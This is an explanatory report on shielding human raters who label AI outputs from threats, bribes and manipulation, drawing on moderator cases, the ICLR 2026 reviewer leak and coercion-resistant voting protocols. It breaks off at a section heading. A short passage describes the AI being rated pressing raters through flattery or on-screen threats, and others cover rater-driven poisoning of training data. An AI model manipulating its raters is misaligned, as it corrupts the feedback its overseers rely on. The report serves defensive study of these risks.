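# Protecting human feedback for AI against coercion of the people who give it

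## How human feedback trains AI systems, and what counts as pressure on a rater

Human feedback consists of judgments that people, called raters, record about an AI system's outputs and that developers use to train or check the system. Each recorded judgment, such as "answer A is better than answer B", is a label. Developers buy labels in large numbers because people can easily recognise many of the qualities wanted in a chatbot, such as tact or caution, but struggle to write them down as rules. This dependence creates a security problem, because anyone who can make raters record something other than what they think can alter what the AI learns or help an unsafe system pass its tests. Elections, peer review, content moderation and industrial auditing face similar problems, and most ideas for protecting raters come from those fields.

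### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. Raters rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority.
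3. The developer fits a reward model to the result. This is a second model, which gives any output a score that predicts how raters would judge it.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

Developers use a reward model because training needs scores for far more outputs than people could read. Some newer methods skip it and train on the labels directly, but they depend on raters just as much.

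At the first step the rater usually sees a prompt and two answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developer then reduced each response to a simple choice between the two. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the online course page *reward model training objectives* states in this form:

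P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

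The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a forced label counts as much as a freely given one. A false label can even change the scores more than a true one, because a label has more effect when the reward model assigned it a low probability. If the model already scores A two points above B, one label for B changes the scores about seven times as much as one label for A.

People also give feedback in ways other than comparing answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists three jobs for outside workers: choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Other raters grade test runs against a list of criteria. Ordinary users give feedback through thumbs-up buttons and requests to pick between two answers, and the training data for Claude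 Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and bug reports, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Expert reviewers may also have to approve other raters' work or give a verdict on a model before its release. An expert's approval may be the only one on file, so it can affect the outcome more than one user's thumbs-up among millions.

### Who the raters are and who holds their records

Most raters work for a labelling vendor, often as contractors, rather than for the developer whose model they judge. The vendor recruits them and sells their work to the developer. One vendor, Mercor, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), puts its network at more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 work in any one week, according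 to a company figure in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A competitor, Surge AI, has more than a million labellers and specialists, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.

*Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) reports that the better-paid part of this workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. At the top of the market, recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

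The case of a Mercor contractor whom 凤凰网 calls Katya shows how far removed a rater can be from the customer. A recruiting firm's advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. To start work, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, which then went to other reviewers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. 凤凰网 used a pseudonym because Katya, like most of the workers in the feature, feared retaliation.

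The vendor and developer have a contract and a long document of instructions. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference labels runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a small one costs about $500,000.

Each delivery contains more than the raters' choices. Anthropic's early interface also let raters add notes and rate the whole conversation. Developers seldom publish the full list of fields they store, but some can be inferred from how they use the data. Removing unreliable raters, a common form of quality control, requires each label to identify its rater. A vendor that pays by the hour needs to record raters' time. A stored label therefore probably links a choice to a person, a time and any comments, and anyone who can read that record can check whether the person obeyed an order. The vendor can usually read it, and the developer often can. Outsiders may get access through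 a leak. According to Dina, the vendor Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a data breach in spring 2026.

### Coercion, bribery, persuasion and deception

Pressure is any influence intended to make a rater record something other than their own judgment of the output. Coercion is pressure applied by making the rater worse off or threatening to do so. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener separates threats from offers using a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. Under a threat, the person would end up worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and under an offer, they would end up better off if they agree. Bribery is a kind of offer. Transparency International's *What is Bribery?* describes its common core as someone in a position of trust voluntarily breaching that trust in exchange for a benefit.

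The line between bribery and coercion is blurred. Kiener cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that an offer is coercive when the person has no acceptable alternative to taking it. A bonus for favourable labels, offered to a contractor who cannot otherwise pay the rent, would be a bribe by Transparency International's definition and might be coercion by Feinberg's. The difference matters when designing a defence because a threatened rater would gladly use a safe way to disobey, while a bribed rater may prefer to help the briber and collect the money.

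Rational persuasion is not pressure, because a rater who reads a good argument, changes their mind and records the new view has recorded their own judgment. Deception and manipulation are harder to classify. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) locates manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists typical tactics, including charm, guilt, exaggeration, nagging and making people doubt their own judgment.

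For human feedback, the most important distinction is whether interference changes the rater's judgment or only the label they record. A threatened or bribed rater still knows which answer is better but records the other one, while a deceived rater sincerely records a false belief. Hiding labels from a coercer can let a threatened rater record their true judgment, but it doesn't help a deceived rater.

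These definitions are harder to apply to employers, who normally back their instructions with the threat of dismissal. Kiener contrasts "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with a demand for sex under the same threat. Some philosophers call only the second coercive, since only the second is illegitimate; others call both coercive and treat legitimacy as a separate matter. Coyne's account of what raters are for helps to distinguish instructions from pressure. In some projects, raters extend the designers' judgment to new cases, and the designers may properly tell them what counts as harmful and overrule their mistakes. In others, raters supply independent evidence or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. A written rule that covers all outputs is an instruction in any of these roles, although it may defeat the purpose of asking for independent evidence.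 An order to prefer one company's answers whatever they contain is pressure, because it replaces the judgment the rater was hired to make.

Raters can also give bad labels without being under pressure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Working conditions may also distort labels, a possibility that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats as plausible and testable. Raters may also make honest mistakes or damage the data deliberately. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that individual raters can poison a dataset, particularly where they also write the prompts.

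A developer often cannot tell from a label alone whether the rater was mistaken, malicious or threatened. Honest raters disagree a good deal. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% for an early OpenAI project and 63% for an early Anthropic one. A few forced labels are hard to spot among that many sincere disagreements. But each kind of rater calls for a different response. Training may help a mistaken rater and dismissal may stop a malicious one, but dismissing a threatened rater punishes the victim and leaves the coercer free to threaten someone else.

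### Where pressure comes from

Outsiders are the most familiar source of pressure on raters. A government, a criminal group or a company with a stake in how an AI describes it might threaten or pay raters, much as content moderators in Kenya have received threats over posts they removed. Outsiders usually have to find out who the raters are, and they need a way to check that a rater complied.

A rater's employer and its client are both well placed to apply pressure. The employer, often a vendor, assigns the work, pays for it and can end it at short notice, and it profits from labels that please the client. The client, an AI developer, may want good scores for a model it is about to release. Either can pressure raters without an explicit threat if they can guess which results will keep the project going.

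The third source of pressure is the AI being rated, which can influence the rater through the text on the screen alone. RLHF reinforces whatever gets high scores, so if raters reward flattery or misplaced confidence, training strengthens those habits along with real improvements, whether or not anyone intended it. Lambert lists sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of truth, among the known faults of preference data. A rater who gives in to a threat on the screen records the same false label whether a person or an AI wrote it, although most philosophers, according to Kiener, assume that only people can coerce.

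### What a coercer can demand

In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) showed that a coercer can order people to vote a certain way, vote at random, not vote, or hand over the secret keys they vote with. Earlier designers of electronic voting had focused too narrowly on stopping voters from proving how they voted. A coercer could similarly order a rater to give a particular label, label at random, give no label, or hand over their account.

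The Bradley-Terry formula shows what each would do. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, 80 prefer A, and a coercer controls 20 of those 80.

| Demand on the 20 raters | Labels for A and B | Fitted lead of A | Predicted chance that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Choose B | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Choose at random | 70 and 30, on average | 0.85 | 70% |
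| Record nothing | 60 and 20 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Hand over the account, which the coercer uses to choose B | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 60% |

Even the random labels, which favour neither answer, remove more than a third of A's lead. Surrendering an account has the same immediate effect as entering dictated labels, but the coercer can then keep using the account without the rater.

The comparison with elections has limits. A voter who stays at home loses a vote, while a rater who records nothing usually loses pay as well. A vendor can also replace missing raters, which an election authority cannot do with missing voters, so forcing raters to abstain does lasting harm mainly when the coercer can choose which raters drop out. Juels and colleagues also assume that most of the authorities counting the votes are honest, but a vendor or developer that pressures raters may itself be in charge of counting their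 ratings.

### How far developers still depend on people

Automatic methods have taken over part of the work of giving feedback. A computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct, and many teams use one AI model to judge another's outputs. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them.

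AI companies' spending suggests that they still depend heavily on human feedback. The feature *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on human data in 2025, with most of the money coming from about five firms. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. These sums cover far more than comparisons between two answers. Much of the money now pays professionals to write criteria for good work in fields with no automatic test, such as financial analysis or advertising. This shift probably makes each person's feedback more consequential, since a developer can apply one expert's criteria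 to thousands of outputs.

Published safeguards for this work mostly concern quality and welfare. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, studies how to monitor raters and reward careful work when there is no correct answer to check it against. A coerced rater who falsifies labels carefully and consistently could pass such monitoring. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow safe workplace practices, under "crowd worker wellness standards" in its contracts. Anthropic does not disclose those standards, and the passage does not mention threats or bribes. No developer or vendor is known to have published a protection specifically against coercion, although private contracts may contain some.

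## Recorded cases of outsiders pressing moderators and reviewers

The case for protecting raters from outsiders depends partly on how often outsiders try to influence people who judge content. A defence against very rare attempts may not be justified, particularly if it makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. There is no reliable figure for how often this happens to people who rate AI outputs, and there appears to be no published case of an outsider threatening or bribing one. The public record consists of a small number of cases from content moderation, peer review and Wikipedia.

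### Threats to Facebook moderators in Nairobi

Until March 2023, the outsourcing company Sama ran a centre in Nairobi where moderators decided whether Facebook posts from across Africa broke the platform's rules. Some of them reviewed posts from Ethiopia, where the Oromo Liberation Army (OLA), an outlawed rebel group, was fighting the authorities. These moderators say OLA members threatened them for removing the group's videos.

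The evidence comes from court documents that Foxglove, a British non-profit supporting the moderators, filed in December 2024. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024), one moderator, Abdikadir Alio Guyo, described a message warning moderators of "dire consequences" unless they stopped taking down OLA content. Guyo said a supervisor dismissed the matter. Another moderator, Hamza Diba Tubi, received a message listing the names and addresses of Tubi and several colleagues, and has since been afraid to visit family in Ethiopia.

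Ethiopians had reason to take such exposure seriously. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts how Facebook posts during the Tigray war accused a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare, of links to a different rebel movement. Three weeks after the first post, men followed Amare home from the university and shot him dead. His son is suing Meta, Facebook's owner, in a separate case.

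The moderators say Sama at first accused them of creating a fake account and writing the threats themselves. They say it later agreed to investigate and sent one moderator, whom the rebels had publicly identified, to a safehouse. If the safehouse account is right, Sama came to believe at least one of the threats. Sama told Reuters it was unable to comment on the allegations, and neither Meta nor the OLA responded.

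These statements are sworn, but they come from people seeking compensation, and no court has yet tested them. None of the affidavits Reuters quotes describes a moderator leaving a video up out of fear. The case is therefore evidence that outsiders attempted coercion, but it offers little evidence of whether they succeeded.

The threats are a small part of a larger lawsuit. About 185 moderators sued Meta, Sama and a second contractor, Majorel, in 2023. They claimed that Sama had dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Majorel had then refused to hire them. The companies deny the moderators' claims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). The labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026 (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). In April it ordered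 a Meta director and several people who had given evidence for Sama to appear for cross-examination, but it had yet to set a hearing date (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The dispute was still unresolved in November, when a human rights group was calling for compensation and an investigation of the companies (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

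The OLA could check whether moderators had obeyed by looking at Facebook to see if a video was still up. It did not need to know which moderator had made the decision, because it could threaten the whole team. Someone pressing an AI rater would usually be unable to check this. At most, they might notice a slight change in the answers of a model released months later, which many thousands of other labels could also have caused. An expert whose approval decides whether a model goes on sale is more exposed than a rater, because anyone can see whether the release went ahead.

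### The leak of reviewers' names at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main conferences in machine learning. Volunteer researchers review and score submitted papers, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Authors normally don't know who reviewed their work, but in November 2025 a software bug revealed who the reviewers were while they were still discussing the papers. The bug created a natural experiment, since it changed whether outsiders knew the reviewers' names without any researcher arranging it.

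The bug was in OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to run peer review. According to ICLR's account, the organisers learned of the bug at 10:09 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had copied the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for over 10,000 submissions, which ICLR puts at 45% of the conference, and the file was circulating online. Early the next morning the organisers discovered that one person had posted public comments on 600 papers, identifying their reviewers.

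Some authors and reviewers apparently tried to collude. ICLR's organisers also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated "multiple reviewers" and offered them bribes. ICLR did not publish who these people were, what they offered or how many reviewers they approached.

The organisers responded in three steps, all within 37 hours of learning about the bug:

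1. They stopped reviewers from editing their reviews, so that further pressure could not change a score.
2. They restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, because they had reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November.
3. They gave every paper a new area chair, so that anyone holding the leaked file would no longer know whom to approach.

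The new area chairs read the original reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion up to the freeze, and then had to judge how the discussion would have ended. ICLR gave them more time and put them in groups of three to consult on difficult papers. The organisers decided against the simplest option, starting again with new reviewers, because they thought the extra work unreasonable. Their remedy also erased the new scores of reviewers whom the authors had honestly persuaded.

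ICLR eventually made decisions on 13,763 papers. In a retrospective, it found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. It also reported that many of the cases of collusion, threats and harassment came from outside the research community. It banned offenders within the community and rejected their papers.

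The similar acceptance pattern is reassuring about the final programme but is weak evidence about the pressure. If coercers had got 100 papers accepted that deserved rejection, ICLR's acceptance rate among decided papers would have risen by only 0.7 percentage points. The organisers had also already discarded the scores that coercers might have changed. A better test, which ICLR has not published, would compare how scores changed before the reset for papers in the leaked file and papers outside it. Even this would be hard to interpret, because reviewers often change their scores during discussion for good reasons, and people who used the bug earlier may have looked up papers that never appeared in the file.

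This case doesn't give a rate either, because "multiple" could mean five of the conference's 18,054 reviewers or five hundred. But the speed of the reports suggests that some people were already willing to threaten or bribe reviewers and only needed their names. Few complaints under anonymity may therefore mean that anonymity is working, rather than that nobody wants to influence the result.

The bug also exposed reviewers at ACL, KDD, ICML and elsewhere, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), but these conferences suffered less harm. At ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-technology conferences, the effect was "very minor" because reviewers had finished almost all their work and only a few late reviews could still be influenced (*Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025)). The difference suggests that a leak is most dangerous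 between the time outsiders learn a judge's name and the time the judgment becomes final. That interval may be a few minutes for a single comparison of two AI answers, but a rater who works on one project for weeks can be pressured over every label still to come.

Outsiders may sometimes be able to identify an anonymous reviewer without a leak. *ECHO* (2026) describes a method for linking an anonymous review to a paper that the reviewer submitted to the same venue. The method compares the review's subject matter and writing style with those of candidate papers, then has a language model re-rank the 20 best matches. It needs only documents that conferences routinely release. It would be useless against most comparison labels, because a bare choice between answers A and B contains no prose to analyse. Raters who write comments or detailed grading criteria are more exposed, although an attacker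 would need both that text and a sample of their other writing.

ICLR's remedy would be hard to copy in a human feedback pipeline. ICLR had reliable earlier scores to restore, but a rater often records a label only once. If a coercer had already reached the rater by then, there would be no honest label to restore. A developer could discard every label recorded after the exposure, but would have to know when the exposure began and retrain any reward model already trained on those labels.

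### State pressure on Wikipedia editors

The best-known case of a government pressing a volunteer editor happened in France. In March 2013 the domestic intelligence service, then called the DCRI, asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, to delete a French-language article about a military radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute. The foundation asked which passages were secret, received no specific answer and refused. In early April the service summoned Rémi Mathis, the president of the association Wikimédia France and a volunteer administrator who could delete pages. According to the association, officers threatened to detain and prosecute him unless he deleted the article on the spot. Mathis had not written the article, but he deleted it.

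An administrator in Switzerland soon restored the page, and the publicity made it for a time the most-read article on French Wikipedia. The attempt failed because Wikipedia keeps a public log of deletions and because someone outside the reach of French police had the same powers as Mathis. A forced label in a private dataset would have neither safeguard, because nobody outside the company could see it and other raters would have no reason to look for it.

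In March 2022 Belarusian police arrested Mark Bernstein, a prolific editor of Russian-language Wikipedia, after a Telegram channel published his personal details and accused him of spreading false information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Unlike the people who approached ICLR's reviewers, a government pressing its own residents does not need to hide or pay anyone, and the victim cannot go to the police. Governments also care how chatbots describe them, so raters who judge answers about politics are plausible targets, but this is an inference from the Wikipedia cases and no one has documented it happening.

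The closest recorded dispute over AI data work concerns an employer. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a new Kenyan lawsuit by former Sama workers who labelled and evaluated material for training Meta's AI, including recordings from its smart glasses. They accuse Meta and Sama of intimidation and of punishing people who objected to the work, but they do not allege that outsiders tried to change their labels.

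### Carelessness, fraud and money

Ordinary failings have left far more evidence than threats have. Naddaf reported in Nature that Pangram Labs, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, classed about 21% of ICLR 2026's 75,800 reviews, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated. The number of reviews that outsiders influenced is unknown but probably much smaller. AI-text detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written review may still contain a sound judgment. Even so, reviewers who avoided the work probably did more damage than those who gave in to a threat.

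Recorded cases of fraud are also easier to find than cases of coercion. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 uncovered 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. Someone who wants to influence a decision can become a reviewer under a false name, with no victim who might complain. Anyone who wants to corrupt AI training data may be able to do the same, since labelling vendors recruit large numbers of people online. Threatening a stranger is riskier, and the attacker must keep checking that the stranger obeys. Outsiders who need an insider's help can often pay for it, and money is a much more common motive than coercion among convicted spies. Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that careless or inconsistent raters can change many majority verdicts even without an attacker.

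This argument is strong for bulk comparison work, where changing one label among thousands is hardly worth threatening someone, but weaker when a single expert approves a dataset or a release. An impostor would struggle to get that position, so threatening the person who holds it may be the only way to influence the decision.

The sceptic's comparison also relies on counts produced by different methods. Software can scan 75,800 reviews for signs of AI writing, but no comparable tool exists for threats, which usually become known only if the victim reports them. Successful coercers and bribed reviewers have good reason to keep quiet. Recorded cases therefore probably overrepresent attempts that failed or became public for some other reason.

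Paid moderators and raters have particular reasons to stay silent. Coda Story (2023) interviewed moderators in Nairobi who earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Many were migrants or refugees who could not safely go home, and one had signed a nondisclosure agreement that threatened legal action for revealing that the work was for Facebook. Another, at Majorel, stopped seeing the company's therapist after a manager brought up something she had said in confidence. According to Muthoni, the agreement in the 2026 lawsuit bound workers even after it expired, and a separate exit form barred them from discussing their work for five years. Workers under such terms may not know whether reporting a threat would break their contract. The moderators who reported threats from the OLA say their employer called them liars.

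ICLR's reviewers were better placed to report threats than the moderators in Nairobi. Most do not depend on one conference for their careers, and the organisers wrote to them offering support and asked people to report misconduct. This may be one reason why reports from ICLR arrived within days, while those from Nairobi became public in a lawsuit. Counting complaints would therefore make reviewing for ICLR look more dangerous than moderating in Nairobi, even if the moderators faced more threats.

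### How a survey could measure the pressure

A survey could reach people who would never make a complaint, but many would still hesitate to admit on a form that someone had threatened or bribed them. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which uses chance to give every respondent an innocent explanation for their answer. In a common later version, each rater privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "In the past year, has anyone outside the company threatened you, or offered you something, to change a judgment?" Raters who roll a one must say yes and those who roll a six must say no, whatever the truth. The rest answer truthfully. Political scientists have used this design in Nigeria to ask civilians about their contacts with armed groups.

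The researcher cannot tell why any one person said yes, but can estimate the share of the whole group that experienced pressure. If p is that share, then:

P(yes) = 1/6 + (2/3) × p, and so p = (P(yes) − 1/6) / (2/3)

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 raters say yes. About 167 of those answers come from people who rolled a one. The other 83 come from the roughly 667 people who answered truthfully. Since 83 is about 12.5% of 667, outsiders had pressed an estimated 12.5% of all raters.

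Each respondent is only partly protected. In this example, a person who said yes has a 42% chance of having experienced pressure, compared with 12.5% for a rater picked at random. An employer could not treat a yes as a confession, but might still become suspicious. If fewer people gave forced answers, the estimate would be more precise, but each yes would reveal more.

The added randomness makes rare events hard to measure. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 raters, next to the margin for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

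| True share pressed | Expected share saying yes | Margin with the die | Margin with a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.3% | ±3.5 points | ±0.6 points |
| 5% | 20.0% | ±3.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| 12.5% | 25.0% | ±4.0 points | ±2.0 points |

A survey of this size could show that pressure was common, but it could not distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. Narrowing the margin of error to half a percentage point at that rate would take about 50,000 respondents, more than the vendor Mercor has working in a given week. Surveys are useless for detecting rare threats against a few dozen expert reviewers, and confidential interviews by someone outside the company would probably reveal more.

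The method also depends on people following the die's result. Some respondents who roll a one refuse to say yes because the answer feels like an admission. If a tenth of all raters in the example said no regardless of their roll, the share of yes answers would drop from 25% to 22.5% and the estimate from 12.5% to 8.75%. A coercer could cause the same error by ordering victims to say no. Raters would also have to trust that nobody could see the roll. If a vendor monitors their computers, they would need a physical die and an independently run survey on a device the vendor does not control.

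A survey should ask separately about threats from outsiders and demands from managers, because they call for different protections. A question that asked only about "pressure" would mix the two. The survey should also separate threats from bribes, and attempts from cases in which the rater changed a label. No question would detect manipulation by an AI system if the rater had not noticed it.

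## The case for making a rater's labels impossible to prove

Threats and bribes have little force if the person making them cannot check whether the target complied. Cryptographers who design voting systems therefore try to make it impossible for anyone, including the voter, to prove how the voter voted. Polling booths have served this purpose since Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856. Internet voting removes the booth, and many AI raters also work on their own computers with nobody to guarantee their privacy. Research on internet voting is therefore the closest model for protecting labels.

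### Why it is not enough to deny voters a receipt

In 1994 Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced receipt-freeness, the property that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Under a receipt-free system, a voter can take a vote buyer's money and then vote for someone else. Other researchers later showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's scheme lacked this property, which is difficult to achieve. In a simple electronic election, for example, voters post encrypted ballots on a public board. A coercer can prepare an encrypted ballot, give it to the voter and check that it appears on the board.

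Even a truly receipt-free system only stops a coercer from dictating a particular vote. It leaves voters exposed to the other three demands that Juels and colleagues identified:

- **Forced random votes.** Nobody learns which candidate a randomly composed ballot supports, but it probably cancels the voter's real choice. A Republican could use such ballots to reduce the Democratic lead in a heavily Democratic district.
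- **Forced abstention.** Most receipt-free systems checked voters' identities in public when they voted, so a coercer could see who had taken part and punish anyone who disobeyed an order to stay away.
- **Surrender of credentials.** Earlier systems gave the coercer ways to test a secret key, so the voter could not hand over a false one.

Coercion resistance includes receipt-freeness and also requires that voters can deceive a coercer about whether they obeyed any of the three demands.

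### The 2005 protocol step by step

Juels and colleagues' solution was to hide voters' identities when they vote and to check afterwards, without revealing who they are, that each ballot came from a registered voter. Every voter has a credential, a secret random value that makes their ballot count. The election then works as follows:

1. **Registration.** A registrar confirms that a person may vote and privately gives them a credential.
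2. **The encrypted roll.** The registrar publishes the voters' names, each with an encrypted copy of that voter's credential. Only a majority of the election authorities, working together, can decrypt anything.
3. **Voting.** The voter encrypts their choice and their credential separately and posts both on a public board through an anonymous channel. They attach a mathematical proof that the choice is one of the listed candidates, without revealing which one.
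4. **Removing duplicates.** The authorities discard ballots with invalid proofs. They compare the encrypted credentials on the rest in pairs, using a test that reveals whether two encrypted values are equal and nothing else. They keep one ballot for each credential.
5. **Mixing.** A series of servers shuffles the ballots and re-encrypts them, so that nobody can match a ballot that went in with one that came out. The servers do the same to the roll.
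6. **Discarding fakes.** The authorities use the equality test again to compare each ballot's credential with those on the roll, and drop any ballot without a match.
7. **The tally.** The authorities decrypt the choices on the remaining ballots and count them.

A voter under threat makes up another random value and claims it is their credential. The coercer can vote with this fake credential, or watch the voter do so, and the ballot will look like any other until the authorities drop it in step 6. The voter casts a real ballot later, in private. The coercer can't enforce an order to abstain either, because nobody can see who posted which ballot.

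The coercer learns how many ballots had bad credentials. If there were only one, the count would expose the voter who supplied that credential, so honest voters, authorities or even outsiders need to post some fake ballots as cover.

### What the protocol assumes and costs

Registration is the most delicate stage. The coercer must not watch registration, intercept the credential or obtain a record of the process afterwards, and the registrar must not leak the credential. Juels and colleagues suggested delivering credentials by post or in person. After registration, voters still need an anonymous connection and a moment alone to cast their real ballots. The protocol is not designed for a coercer who constantly looks over the voter's shoulder or monitors their computer. A majority of the authorities must also be honest.

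The coercer must also be unsure how other people will vote. If a coercer orders one person to abstain and knows that all 100 other eligible voters will take part, a total of 101 votes would reveal that the person voted, and no cryptography could prevent that.

Comparing ballots in pairs makes the protocol slow, because the work grows with the square of the number of voters. Removing duplicates from 1,000 ballots takes 499,500 comparisons, and checking those ballots against a roll of 1,000 names takes up to a million more. With a million voters, both figures would be about a million times larger. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) reports that the work in later designs grows only in proportion to the number of voters. It also reports that other researchers found a statistical attack on the 2005 protocol, which leaks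 information when people vote more than once. The proposed repair made the protocol even slower.

### A definition in two parts

Juels and colleagues defined coercion resistance through a game. A coin flip determines whether the voter obeys or evades the coercer, who then has to guess which. A system is coercion-resistant if a coercer who can see everything it publishes guesses almost no better than one who sees only the final result.

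Küsters, Truderung and Vogt later gave a more general definition, which Qiao and colleagues adopt. It requires a counter-strategy that a coerced voter can follow, with two properties that hold whatever the coercer does:

1. The voter almost certainly achieves their own goal, such as getting their true vote counted.
2. The coercer's success in telling whether the voter obeyed or used the counter-strategy is no greater than a limit, δ.

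Both conditions are needed, because a voter who simply obeys gives the coercer nothing to detect without voting as they wish, and one who openly refuses may vote freely but is easily caught. The limit δ usually cannot be as low as blind guessing would achieve, because the result itself contains information about how people voted.

This is a serious problem for raters, since a comparison between two AI answers may have only a few labels. Suppose a coercer orders a rater to choose B and later sees the totals for that comparison, but the rater secretly chooses A. If everyone else also chose A, the total for B is zero, which proves that the rater disobeyed. If each of n colleagues independently chooses A with a probability of 80%, the chance that they all do is 0.8^n. That is 64% with two colleagues, 41% with four, and about 1% with 19. A developer would therefore have to hide the totals for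 individual comparisons as well as the raters' names.

### Re-voting and the need for a secret agreed beforehand

The main alternative to fake credentials is to let people vote again. A voter obeys the coercer and later, when alone, casts another ballot that replaces the first. According to *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025), Estonia uses this method and is the only country to have deployed a coercion-resistant internet voting system. Re-voting is easier to understand than fake credentials and doesn't require voters to hide anything beforehand. But a coercer can defeat it by forcing a vote just before the deadline, or by keeping the voter's identity card until the election is over. About 98% of Estonia's online voters vote only once, so a second ballot may also stand out if the coercer can see that someone cast it.

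Loki, a voting system published in 2024, was meant to solve last-minute coercion. It lets voters cast their free ballot before or after the coercer's visit. Each ballot contains an encrypted list of which of the voter's earlier ballots they cast freely. Under pressure, the voter supplies a false list, and the server ignores that ballot.

Qiao and colleagues found that the coercer could often guess the true list, because most people vote only once or twice and there are few possibilities to try. Using data from Estonia's 2021 local elections, they calculated that a coercer with enough time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80% of the time. The voter could not easily undo the damage, since a correct list would now have to include the coercer's ballots.

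Qiao and colleagues also proved that this weakness extends beyond Loki. Their proof covers systems that count a voter's last valid ballot and decide whether it was cast freely by checking a signal inside it against that voter's own record. No such system can resist coercion if it allows the private moment to come at any time and the voter and the authorities have not agreed on a secret beforehand. The researchers believe that all known coercion-resistant protocols meet the proof's conditions.

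Suppose a coercer has copied a voter's key, and the coercer and the voter each send one ballot. Without the secret, the voter has only the key, so the coercer can produce anything the voter can, and the server cannot determine who sent which ballot. The coercer can exploit either rule for choosing between the ballots, by waiting until the deadline if the later one counts or by voting first if the earlier one does.

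After reviewers' names leaked, ICLR's organisers restored the earliest scores because the pressure had come late, whereas re-voting systems count the latest ballot because their designers expect pressure to come early. Letting raters correct their labels would protect them from a coercer who leaves before the data becomes final, but not from one who acts just before then. Giving raters a secret when they join a project could protect them in both cases.

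### Real and fake credentials on paper

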